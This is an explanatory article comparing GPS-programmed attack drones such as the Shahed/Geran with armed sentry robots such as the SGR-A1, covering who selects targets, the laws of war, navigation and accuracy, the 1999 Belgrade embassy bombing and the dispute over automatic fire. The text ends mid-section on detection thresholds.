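# Autonomous sentry robots and GPS-programmed drones: who decides to use lethal force

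## What has to be decided before a weapon fires

A GPS-programmed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies by satellite and inertial navigation to coordinates a person entered before launch. Inertial navigation calculates the aircraft's position from its turns and accelerations, which onboard instruments measure. An autonomous sentry robot is an armed machine, fixed or mobile, that watches an area, detects intruders and can fire with a person's approval or, in some settings, without it. Both weapons can strike without anyone touching a control, but they differ in who selects the target.

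Suppose a crew wants to destroy a fuel depot 200 kilometres away. Analysts have found the depot on satellite pictures, an officer has approved the strike, and someone types in the latitude and longitude. The drone flies there and explodes, even if a column of refugees has since stopped beside the tanks.

Suppose an armed robot guards a strip of border. Its cameras and heat sensors scan the ground, and software compares what they detect with a target profile, a stored pattern of heat, shape or movement. In one setting, when a person crosses the strip and matches the profile, the robot alerts a guard, who looks at the image and decides whether it should fire. In the other setting, the robot fires without asking a guard. In that case nobody has chosen that particular person as a target, but somebody decided, perhaps months earlier, that anything matching the profile in that strip should be shot.

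### The steps of an attack

Soldiers use the word "targeting" for a longer process than aiming, which is its everyday meaning. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), treats targeting as a process that begins before anyone uses force. British doctrine defines it as the command process of identifying, selecting and prioritising targets.

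American forces call the short-notice version the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The dynamic targeting steps in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the official US manual on targeting, follow that order from "find" to "engage". Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains that intelligence finds the intended target, then its coordinates are fixed and its movements followed before anyone picks a weapon. Benitez's *It's About Time* (2017) recounts a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. US troops captured Hussein alive that December, so completing the steps quickly does not guarantee that the first one, finding the target, was done correctly.

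NATO's procedure for planned strikes is slower. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, follows a candidate target through it. Staff put the candidate on a list and check the intelligence behind it. Reviewers ask whether it is a lawful military objective. Commanders rank the remaining candidates, and the crew that attacks must first make a positive identification, which means confirming by sight or sensor that this is the approved target. Sari concludes that people, and increasingly software, select targets by discarding candidates stage by stage until a few are left, never in one act of choice.

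A simpler sequence is enough to compare the drone with the robot. Someone or something has to find an object, identify it, select it rather than something else, decide to attack, engage (apply force) and assess the result.

| Step | GPS-programmed drone | Sentry robot that needs approval | Sentry robot that fires without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | People, before launch | The robot's sensors, during the watch | The robot's sensors, during the watch |
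| Identify | People, before launch | The robot matches a profile; a person checks the picture | The robot matches a profile |
| Select | People, before launch | A person, after the alert | The robot, on a match |
| Decide | People, at launch at the latest | A person, just before firing | People, on activation, for every later match |
| Engage | The drone, at the coordinates | The robot | The robot |
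| Assess | People, after the strike | People, after the shot | People, after the shot |

Two words in that table can cause confusion, and one is "identify". Sari counts at least five meanings of it in the Geneva talks on these weapons, ranging from detecting an object to finding that it is legally a military objective. When a sentry robot matches a warm moving shape to a profile, it identifies the shape in a sense much closer to detection than to a legal finding.

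The other is "decide". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in the laws of war, objects to talk of weapons making decisions. It argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. That is right as a matter of responsibility, and the last column of the table follows it. But an officer who sends a drone to a depot approves an attack on a known object, whereas a guard who sets a robot to fire without approval is accepting a rule, and the robot's sensors and software then determine whom it fires at.

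### Who chose, how long before, and on what information

We can see the difference in any strike by asking who chose the particular target, how long before impact they chose it, and what information they had.

A person chooses the drone's target, but the strike can come long afterward. Cruise missiles reach their targets in much the same way, and Scharre and Horowitz (2015) give their flight times as up to several hours in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The people who launch such a weapon may have no fresh view of the target just before impact, so they rely on what kind of target it is and a general estimate of how many civilians are likely to be near it. Scharre and Horowitz add that people have fired at places they could not see since at least the catapult.

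When a sentry robot fires without human approval, people have chosen the target profile, the strip of ground and the hours of operation, but nobody has chosen the individual. Live sensor readings determine the target at the last moment. The ICRC says that users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

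The drone's information may be detailed, including weeks of photographs, intercepted calls and a lawyer's opinion, but out of date, while the robot has current information but less of it. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. In sensor data, the two movements could look much the same. Anyone who considers the drone clearly more controlled still has to explain why an old human decision is better than a current sensor match. A good answer is that someone examined this target and can be asked why they chose it, but that does not protect the refugees beside the fuel tanks.

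### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. "Automatic" usually describes a simple mechanical response, as in a toaster, a tripwire or a mine. "Automated" describes a more complex machine that follows rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict by reading the code. The boundaries are unclear, and people disagree about where a given system belongs. On this scale, a sentry robot that checks heat and shape against fixed thresholds is automated rather than autonomous, even if it shoots people without human approval.

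The scale measures how complicated the machine is, but most of the worry about weapons is about which tasks people have handed over to them, and even a very simple device can take over a grave task. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster both work by simple switches with no person involved once they are on, but only the mine kills. They therefore think it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function it performs on its own.

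Governments and experts define autonomous weapons very differently. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* cites a 2011 British definition under which an autonomous system can understand "higher level intent and direction", a standard that suggests general artificial intelligence. At the other extreme, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Arab News, that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. The ICRC also counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them because a mine typically just reacts, without applying criteria or selecting between possible targets.

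The dispute over definitions matters because a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover whatever its definition covers. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) found that official definitions focus on different aspects of the weapons, which makes it harder to agree on rules. Still, most definitions now depend on whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The self-firing sentry robot meets that test, but the GPS-programmed drone does not.

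### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role. The "loop" is the cycle that runs from sensing something to acting on it. With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can step in.

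Scharre and Horowitz class weapons like the GPS-programmed drone as "in the loop" because a person decided to hit that specific target. The label doesn't depend on control over the flight, so it applies even if the drone has no radio link and nobody can call it back after launch. It covers guided weapons that can receive a new target or an abort order in the air as well as those that are "fire and forget".

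Flipping a switch can move a sentry robot from one category to another. Scharre and Horowitz found some sources saying that a South Korean sentry robot could fire by itself under supervision, and others saying that a person had to authorise every shot. Outsiders often cannot settle such questions. Anews notes in a November 2026 explainer that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a given attack.

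A person on the loop also has less control than the term suggests. In 2015 at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defences supervised in this way, mostly to shoot down missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement, and can then only prevent the next one. Those defences fire at objects, whereas a sentry robot may kill a person before its supervisor can stop it.

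Not every military requires a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) states in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy has no such requirement, although officials and commentators often say it does.

None of this depends much on whether a pilot is on board. The operator of a remotely piloted drone can watch the target on a screen and choose when to fire, much as a pilot in a cockpit would. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz wrote that drones were remotely piloted, with a person in control of any weapons use at all times. Drones had no pilot on board then either, but that description no longer fits every drone because some now select targets.

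### Navigation, targeting and artificial intelligence

A self-driving car drives without help, but its passenger chooses the destination. Scharre and Horowitz use this comparison to show that a machine can be autonomous in one function and fully under human control in another. Autonomy in navigation covers steering, holding height, correcting for wind and following a route. Some cruise missiles navigate by measuring the ground below with a radar altimeter and comparing the result with a stored map. Yet a missile that flies to coordinates fixed in advance has, in Sari's words, "no target selection capability at all". The ICRC likewise holds that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that people have already defined, does not by itself qualify a system as an autonomous weapon.

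Autonomy in targeting means that the machine uses sensor data to select the particular object or person to attack. This is separate from the ability to travel, so a gun bolted to a concrete post can have it while a drone that crosses half a country unaided can lack it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), accordingly treats robotic sentry weapons and guided munitions as separate classes.

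Neither kind of autonomy depends on artificial intelligence. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Software that recognises targets automatically dates from the 1970s, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), a summary of the SIPRI survey. The summary described machine learning in weapons as still experimental, because the results were hard to predict. That description is now out of date, as the ICRC lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends. Unpredictability remains a worry, and it is the main reason adding AI to a weapon that already selects its own targets makes the legal problem worse.

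AI is also used in decision-support systems, which sift data and suggest targets to people but apply no force themselves. The American Project Maven, for example, uses computer vision to pick out objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. A simple GPS-programmed drone may therefore fly to a coordinate that an AI system proposed, while a sentry robot with a heat sensor and a few fixed rules contains no AI. An AI-proposed target does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, but whether a person really chose that target depends on how carefully they checked the suggestion.

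### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to both machines. The three rules that matter most for them are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Combatants who are surrendering, or who are wounded and defenceless, are also protected from attack.

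Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The duty of precaution is to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Above all, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari observes that verification has to come first, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against a target's value before establishing that the target is lawful.

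## How a GPS-programmed drone reaches its target

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits. The basic version flies to programmed coordinates. Russia has launched Shahed-136s at Ukraine since 2022 and now builds its own version, the Geran-2. According to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the earliest Gerans followed preprogrammed paths and had no link through which operators could learn whether a strike had worked. Russia has since added cameras and radio links to many Gerans, which let an operator redirect the drone in flight, so the name Geran-2 now covers weapons that work in quite different ways.

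The GPS-programmed drone descends from the cruise missile. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, compares the Shahed to a slow cruise missile with a propeller, and the munitions researchers at OSMP record the nickname "the poor man's cruise missile". According to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, Iranian engineers copied the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radars, and added satellite navigation to make the small Shahed-131, which they then enlarged into the 136. The Shahed is simpler than the older Harpy, which finds its own targets.

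Reed (2026), in *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*, gives a launch weight of roughly 200 kg, a speed of about 185 km/h and a commonly cited range of 1,000 to 2,500 km. The range is given so broadly partly because estimates differ, with some stopping at 2,000 km and the US Defense Intelligence Agency giving 2,500 km. Reed puts the price at $20,000 to $50,000 and considers this low price the drone's decisive quality, since defenders may spend several million dollars on a missile to shoot one down.

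### From a target to a set of coordinates

In his testimony to Congress, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, John Hamre (1999), then US deputy secretary of defense, describes how a target gets onto a list. Political leaders first set out what commanders may and may not attack. The rest resembles the NATO procedure that Sari followed. Analysts collect the evidence and the location in a folder, and senior officers review it and ask whether a different hour or direction of attack would spare bystanders.

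Hamre was describing American practice, and Russian or Iranian planners may work quite differently. But all planners have to program this kind of drone with the target's coordinates, because it can't use a street address. Hamre notes that an oil refinery is fairly easy to locate because it is large and distinctive, whereas an office building in a big city is much harder to locate.

Planners also choose a route, which need not be a straight line. In November 2023 a Geran turned up in Ukraine with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail. CSIS reports that Ukrainian analysts thought the modem was meant to transmit the drone's position. If the signal stopped before the drone reached its target, Russian operators could guess that there were air defences at that spot and send later drones around it.

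A small rocket launches the drone from a container, often mounted on a truck, and a 50-horsepower piston engine then powers its flight. Hinged fins at the rear correct its course. At the final coordinates, the drone descends and its warhead explodes on impact. The first Geran drones in Ukraine carried a two-stage warhead of about 54 kg, with the first stage designed to pierce armour and the second to explode behind it.

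A cheap drone like the basic Shahed can fly so far because nobody has to monitor its flight. In *Networking the Shahed* (Luftlage, January 2026), the analyst Fabian Hinz contrasts it with loitering munitions, armed drones that circle an area until a target is found and then dive into it. Most loitering munitions depend on a radio link to an operator, which limits their range to several tens of kilometres without a relay. A drone that needs no link can fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres, but it can hit only stationary targets.

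### Satellite and inertial navigation

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from how long radio signals take to arrive. The US government's explainer *How GPS Works* describes a constellation of at least 24 satellites, 20,350 km up, each broadcasting its location and the exact time from an atomic clock. The receiver notes when a signal arrives and calculates

distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of broadcast).

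A signal from a satellite directly overhead takes about 0.068 seconds to reach the receiver. The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere centered on that satellite. Three such spheres generally meet at two points, one of which is usually far out in space, so three satellites seem to be enough to locate the receiver.

They would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. Light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by that much puts every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside the three coordinates of its position. As Scientific American explains, four satellites give four equations, which are enough to solve for four unknowns. For each satellite i,

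√((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) = c × (Tᵢ − b),

where (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) the satellite's, c the speed of light, Tᵢ the measured travel time and b the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead.

"GPS" is strictly the name of the American system. Russia's system, GLONASS, works on the same principle. Engineers call all such systems GNSS, for global navigation satellite systems.

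Inertial navigation adds up the aircraft's own movements from the launch point, so it has no outside signal for an enemy to block. However, small measurement errors accumulate, and the estimated position drifts. A constant acceleration error a produces a position error of about ½at² after time t, so a sensor that reads a thousandth of a metre per second squared too high causes an error of under 2 metres after one minute but 180 metres after ten.

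The drone combines inertial and satellite navigation. The inertial unit guides it between satellite fixes or when the signal drops out, and each new fix corrects the drift that has built up. Missile Matters' *Can Ukraine Jam Russian Ballistic Missiles?* gives figures for ballistic missiles, which combine the two methods in the same way. On inertial guidance alone, the export version of a Russian short-range missile is thought to have a typical error of up to 200 metres after 300 km. With satellite corrections, modern missiles of that class can land within 5 to 10 metres of the target. A Shahed probably depends even more on the corrections, because it flies for hours rather than the few minutes those missiles take.

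### How close it lands

Accuracy is usually measured by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the shots land. A weapon with a CEP of 10 metres therefore misses the aim point by more than 10 metres half the time, and sometimes by much more.

If the errors scatter evenly in all directions around the aim point and follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the chance of landing within a distance r is

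P = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²).

The formula comes from the standard result for such errors, P = 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. Setting P to one half at r = CEP gives σ in terms of the CEP, and substituting that value turns the exponential into a power of two.

With a CEP of 10 metres, about 94% of shots land within 20 metres of the target. The ratio of distance to CEP is 2, its square is 4, and 1 − 2⁻⁴ is 15/16. With a CEP of 100 metres, fewer than 3% land within 20 metres. For a warhead of around 50 kg, that can be the difference between wrecking a transformer and leaving a crater in the field next to it.

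Published descriptions of the Shahed's accuracy are much vaguer than this. Robert Tollast, an analyst at RUSI, says in The National's *Iran relies on Chinese and Russian tech to give drones 'pinpoint accuracy'* (2026) that recent Iranian attacks in the Gulf landed within metres of their targets, a "dramatic improvement" on older, more erratic systems. His impression comes from particular strikes, and misses are less likely to attract attention. Estimates can also change a great deal once somebody counts craters. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle (2024), a military analysis blog, estimated that Iran's ballistic missiles had a CEP of 800 to 900 metres in real conditions, or 500 metres on assumptions very favourable to Iran.

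The formula is also valid only when errors centre on the aim point, which stops being true when an enemy interferes with navigation. Even when the formula is valid, CEP measures only the distance between the aim point and the impact, not whether the planners aimed at the right place.

### The age of the decision

At 185 km/h, a drone takes about 5.4 hours to fly 1,000 km and 13.5 hours to fly 2,500 km, the top of the claimed range.

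Suppose planners launch a drone at a factory at 3 a.m., when the building is empty. It arrives at about 8:24, after the morning shift has come in. The basic Shahed has no sensor that could detect the workers and no link to an operator, so nobody can turn it back, even though the law of war requires attackers to call off some attacks. A competent planner would set the launch time by working backwards from the hour of impact, which would account for shift times but not for a family that takes shelter in the factory while the drone is in flight.

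The flight is only the last part of the delay between the satellite picture of a target and the strike. Before the drone takes off, the target has to be added to a folder and the folder has to be approved.

Faster weapons leave less time for conditions at the target to change before impact, but they can still change. Hamre recalled that in the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, a guided bomb homed in on its intended target, a railway bridge, just as a passenger train reached the aim point. He counted 30 cases of unintended damage in that campaign. In ten of them, as at the bridge, the weapon damaged the right target but also killed civilians.

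### The wrong building in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, a US B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners believed that the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought military equipment. The bombs killed three journalists and injured about 20 embassy staff. They steered to coordinates in the same way as a GPS-programmed drone, and the official inquiries show in detail how wrong coordinates can get through a long series of human checks.

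The fullest account is the one Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave the Chinese government that June (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). He said American analysts had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but none of their three maps showed the building. So an intelligence officer took three landmarks about a mile to the east whose addresses he knew, two hotels and a party headquarters, and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. This assumed that house numbers lined up on parallel streets, which they didn't. Soldiers use the technique to find their rough position in the field, but here it produced a point about 300 metres from the directorate's actual headquarters.

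The next safeguard was a no-strike list, but every database still had the embassy at its old address, some four miles away. The embassy had moved in 1996, American officials had visited the new building, and it was in the phone book. Reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon then studied the target's military value and the risk to its surroundings, but they assumed the location was correct. In his testimony, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) calls the database check circular because reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates an analyst had already put into the database.

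One officer, who had come across the target by chance, had doubts because he remembered reading that the directorate stood a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. He found evidence that supported him, but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list, called Naples again, and heard that the bomber was already on its way. Recollections differ about what he said next. The officers in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the same agency and was a legitimate target.

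Critics of the GPS-programmed drone often point out that nobody can recall it. But the B-2 still dropped its bombs, even though it had a crew on board and a man who suspected the truth was on the telephone during the flight. A way to stop an attack helps only if doubts about the attack reach someone with the authority to act on them.

Pickering told the Chinese that the bombs "hit the target they were aimed at". The weapons were precise and the aim point was 300 metres from the directorate, so there was no realistic chance that a bomb would hit it by luck. Hamre said that analysts had misidentified only this one of more than 900 targets during target development, so the system rarely failed in this way. But that failure rate comes from the department that ran the system, which had not yet found the cause of 14 other cases of unintended damage when he testified.

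All of these accounts are American. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) relied mainly on public documents and gave much the same account. It held that the embassy was clearly a civilian object, but advised against opening an investigation. The United States agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. China did not believe the strike was an accident, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that Beijing angrily rejected the explanation.

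### Jamming, spoofing and drones that stray

A drone can also have the right coordinates and fail to reach them. Satellite signals are very faint when they arrive, around a ten-million-billionth of a watt, so a transmitter on the ground, thousands of kilometres closer than the satellites, can jam them by drowning them in noise. The drone must then navigate by its inertial unit alone, and its position error grows until it picks up the satellites again. A short interruption does little harm to accuracy if the drone gets a good fix before impact. In spoofing, the transmitter imitates the satellite signals so that the receiver calculates a false position, and the drone steers in the wrong direction without detecting the error.

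The main defence against jamming is an antenna with several elements, which can cancel signals from the jammer's direction while still receiving the satellites. According to CSIS, such an antenna can resist one fewer source of interference than it has elements, so one with four elements can resist three sources. The first Gerans had four elements. An antenna with eight elements in a circle was in use by January 2025, and a Chinese one with 16 was in use by March. The National reports that Iran has fitted multi-element antennas to its own Shaheds and ballistic missiles. Ukrainian sources quoted by Luftlage believe that some Gerans can also estimate their position from mobile-phone masts when satellite navigation fails.

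It is hard to establish how well jamming works now. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, electronic warfare, aircraft and mobile gun teams together sharply reduced the Gerans' effectiveness between mid-2023 and mid-2024. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans launched in some night attacks. But the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, found in December 2025 that the 16-element antennas had made the drones better at withstanding electronic warfare, and Hinz writes that analysts generally rate the antennas as effective. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing only some attacks and had an incentive to choose those where jamming worked well. Jamming and the defences against it also change so fast that a figure from one season may be wrong by the next.

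A jammed drone described as "neutralised" still has its fuel and explosives, and it comes down somewhere. The institute's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, which covers August 2024 to March 2025, has separate categories for drones that hit their targets, drones that defenders intercepted, drones reported as "lost", and drones that flew back into Russia or Belarus. A drone in either of the last two categories may have crashed in an empty field, or into a house that no person or machine had selected as a target.

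### Civilian harm

UN monitors recorded 1,396 civilians killed and 7,978 injured in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, according to UN in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). That was 37% more casualties than in the same months of 2025 and more than double the number in 2024. June was the worst month since April 2022. The monitors attribute the rise largely to Russian long-range attacks, which mainly hit cities far from the front. UN in Ukraine reported that missiles and long-range drones killed 84 people and injured 628 in April, accounting for 43% of all civilian casualties that month. Ukraine also uses long-range drones, and UN in Ukraine noted in 2025 that Ukrainian strikes on Russia's Krasnodar and Rostov regions that year had reportedly killed or injured civilians.

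These totals combine drones with missiles, and basic Gerans with those that an operator can steer. They also combine strikes that went astray with strikes that hit their intended targets, so we cannot use them to estimate how much of the harm better navigation would prevent. In some cases it would prevent none, because a more accurate drone is better at destroying a power station. UN News (2026) reports that Russian attacks cut off heating to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian civilians in the coldest winter since 2010.

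A person, not the GPS-programmed drone, chooses the target. That person may have spent weeks checking the site or may have copied an old address from a database. The navigation system cannot distinguish a fuel depot from a maternity ward, so the drone will fly to either one if someone enters its coordinates.

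## How a sentry robot decides whether to fire

In 2003 South Korea began funding a robot that could take over from soldiers on its border with North Korea. The demilitarized zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide, has separated the two countries since 1953, and troops guard its whole length. According to The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ*, a robot was appealing because guarding the border required a great many conscripts and South Korea expected its birth rate to fall.

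The SGR-A1 is a machine gun on a fixed mount, with cameras and software to aim it. Samsung Techwin, then a Samsung subsidiary, and Korea University led its development and had prototypes in 2006. Several accounts call the robot the SGR-1.

According to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), South Korea halted plans to replace human guards after a year-long test that ended in autumn 2007, because the sensors failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. Army Technology reports that in 2010 the army placed armed robots at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarized zone (DMZ). *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) dates the first test in the DMZ to 2010, which doesn't fit StrategyPage's account.

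### From movement to an alarm

At night, a low-light camera and a thermal camera scan the ground, and the robot's software looks for heat and movement. It then has to classify what it finds. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes pattern-recognition software that distinguishes humans from animals and other objects.

Next the robot tracks the person. Samsung Techwin's *SGR Series*, a sales brochure, describes separate surveillance and tracking modules that let the robot follow one intruder while it searches for others. The software or an operator picks which target to follow. A laser rangefinder measures the distance, and motors keep the gun pointed at the target.

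The robot then challenges the person. Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist, mentions equipment for exchanging army codes, and SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* describes a speaker and microphone that let friendly soldiers deactivate the weapon as they approach. If the person has no code, the robot waits for some other response. Velez-Green reports that it can recognise surrender motions, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands.

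Sources disagree about whether the robot could speak. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* reported that it would have no speaker, and The Register found no sign of a way to warn intruders. The accounts may differ because the acoustic device is optional. The brochure lists it, like the gun, as equipment that a customer can choose to include.

In the version with human approval, the robot alerts a control centre and people take over. SIPRI reports that each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. They could talk to the intruder, order the robot to fire, or send soldiers. According to Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border*, the robot could also fire rubber bullets as a warning. In the brochure, the operator uses the weapon to hold intruders back while a "strike team" is on its way. In a version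 without human approval, the robot would fire once the intruder failed to give a code or surrender.

Published figures for the robot's detection range differ by a factor of eight. Tom's Hardware gives 500 metres for the colour camera, Velez-Green gives two miles (3.2 km) by day and one mile at night, and SlashGear gives 4 km by day and 2 km at night. Some may describe different tasks. Through the same lens, a person at 4 km covers about one sixty-fourth as many pixels as at 500 metres, which might be enough to notice movement but not to recognise raised hands.

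The robot's detection range determines how long people have to decide whether to fire. Velez-Green says the gun can hit targets up to 800 metres away. An intruder detected at 3.2 km and walking at 5 km/h needs about 29 minutes to come within range, which leaves plenty of time to find an officer. Hills, trees and fog would shorten that time considerably. If the robot first detects the intruder at 500 metres, he is already within range.

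### The dispute over automatic fire

Scharre and Horowitz found conflicting reports about whether a South Korean sentry robot could fire by itself, and the conflict goes back to the robot's first years. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) write that either a soldier can fire the gun or the robot can do so in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Their one-paragraph description cites no test or manual to support this. Gibson writes that Samsung Techwin openly advertised the robot's ability to fire by itself in 2006, and that South Korea later made a "rhetorical U-turn" on whether it would deploy fully autonomous robots.

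Samsung has explicitly denied that the robots can fire on their own. Velez-Green quotes a 2007 Popular Science article in which the company insisted that a person must engage a key before pressing the "fire" button. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reports that, according to the company, a person in a remote bunker had to make the decision to fire.

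Velez-Green considers the reports that the robot can fire on its own reliable, though he concedes that nobody can be sure. He relies partly on Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it too. One word is weak evidence for this, since an engineer might say the same about a robot he had built to be incapable of firing alone. Velez-Green also lists several news organisations that called the robot autonomous, but their reports add little unless they had separate evidence.

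His better argument is that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad publicity about killer robots on the border. If that is right, their denials are weak evidence, though they could still be true.

Human Rights Watch (2012) called the SGR-1 a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon and said that it fires if a human gives the command. The organization campaigns against autonomous weapons, so it had no obvious reason to play down what the robot could do. SIPRI's survey likewise found that the robot could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control. The brochure lists firing control among the functions of the control centre.

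Both sides could be right about different versions of the robot. Samsung may have built an automatic mode into the prototype and later locked or removed it, though this is a guess. A robot that already detects a person, tracks him and points a gun at him needs very little more to shoot him. TribLive reports that experts thought someone could hack Samsung's robot to make it fire on its own.

Reasonably good evidence indicates that the SGR-A1 could find, track and aim at a person by itself, and that in the trials it alerted people who could order it to fire. The published accounts don't establish whether any version could fire without that order. None of them reports that an SGR-A1 has shot anyone.

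The robot's present status is also unclear. In 2017, SIPRI listed it as retired. SIPRI also stated that it had never stood in the DMZ, because the armistice prohibits weapons there, though the army had tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq. Two years earlier, Velez-Green had written that multiple units were reportedly operational. Some of the confusion may arise because a gun just outside the zone's southern edge could cover part of it. SlashGear notes that the number of robots is classified and that some may still be there. Hanwha, another South Korean conglomerate, has since bought Samsung Techwin.

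### The Super aEgis II and Sentry Tech

There is much less doubt that the Super aEgis II can fire automatically. DODAAM, another South Korean company, finished this turret in 2010. It carries a 12.7 mm machine gun, a larger calibre than the SGR-A1's, and can supposedly lock on to a person at 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night.

SIPRI reports that DODAAM designed the turret to carry out every step by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company revised it to offer three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. The in-the-loop mode requires an operator to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot.

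According to DODAAM, all the turret's users had chosen the in-the-loop mode. Those users reportedly included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which bought the turret to protect air bases and other important sites. But this account comes from the seller and is at least nine years old, and customers can change the mode.

This also helps explain why descriptions of the turret differ so much. StrategyPage (2011), describing how soldiers used the turret, calls it remote controlled and says that human operators decide whether it can fire. The other two sources describe what it could do. New Atlas describes a fully autonomous mode as well as a manual one, and IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes a robot that detects and fires at people autonomously.

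The arms company Rafael makes Israel's Sentry Tech, also called See-Shoot. The Israeli army installed it along the Gaza border in 2007, in pillboxes hundreds of metres apart. SIPRI reports that when the system detects a person, it can only alert an operator, who takes control remotely, warns the person through the turret's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot based on the person's reaction. SIPRI suggests that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name for all three robots as armies were using them in 2017.

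South Korea has kept adding machines to the border, not all of them armed. Janes (2021) described a surveillance robot that runs along a rail at 5 metres per second and can detect an object 30 cm across at more than 1 km by day and more than 200 metres at night. StrategyPage's *Korea* (June 2026) again mentioned unmanned guard towers with machine guns, which it said South Korea had installed sixteen years earlier. The description closely follows the site's 2011 report on the Super aEgis II, so it is weak evidence of what is installed there now or how soldiers operate it.

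### Where to set the threshold

The software in a sentry robot has to turn an unclear picture into a yes or a no. A typical detector scores each shape on how well it matches the target profile and flags any shape that scores above a set threshold.

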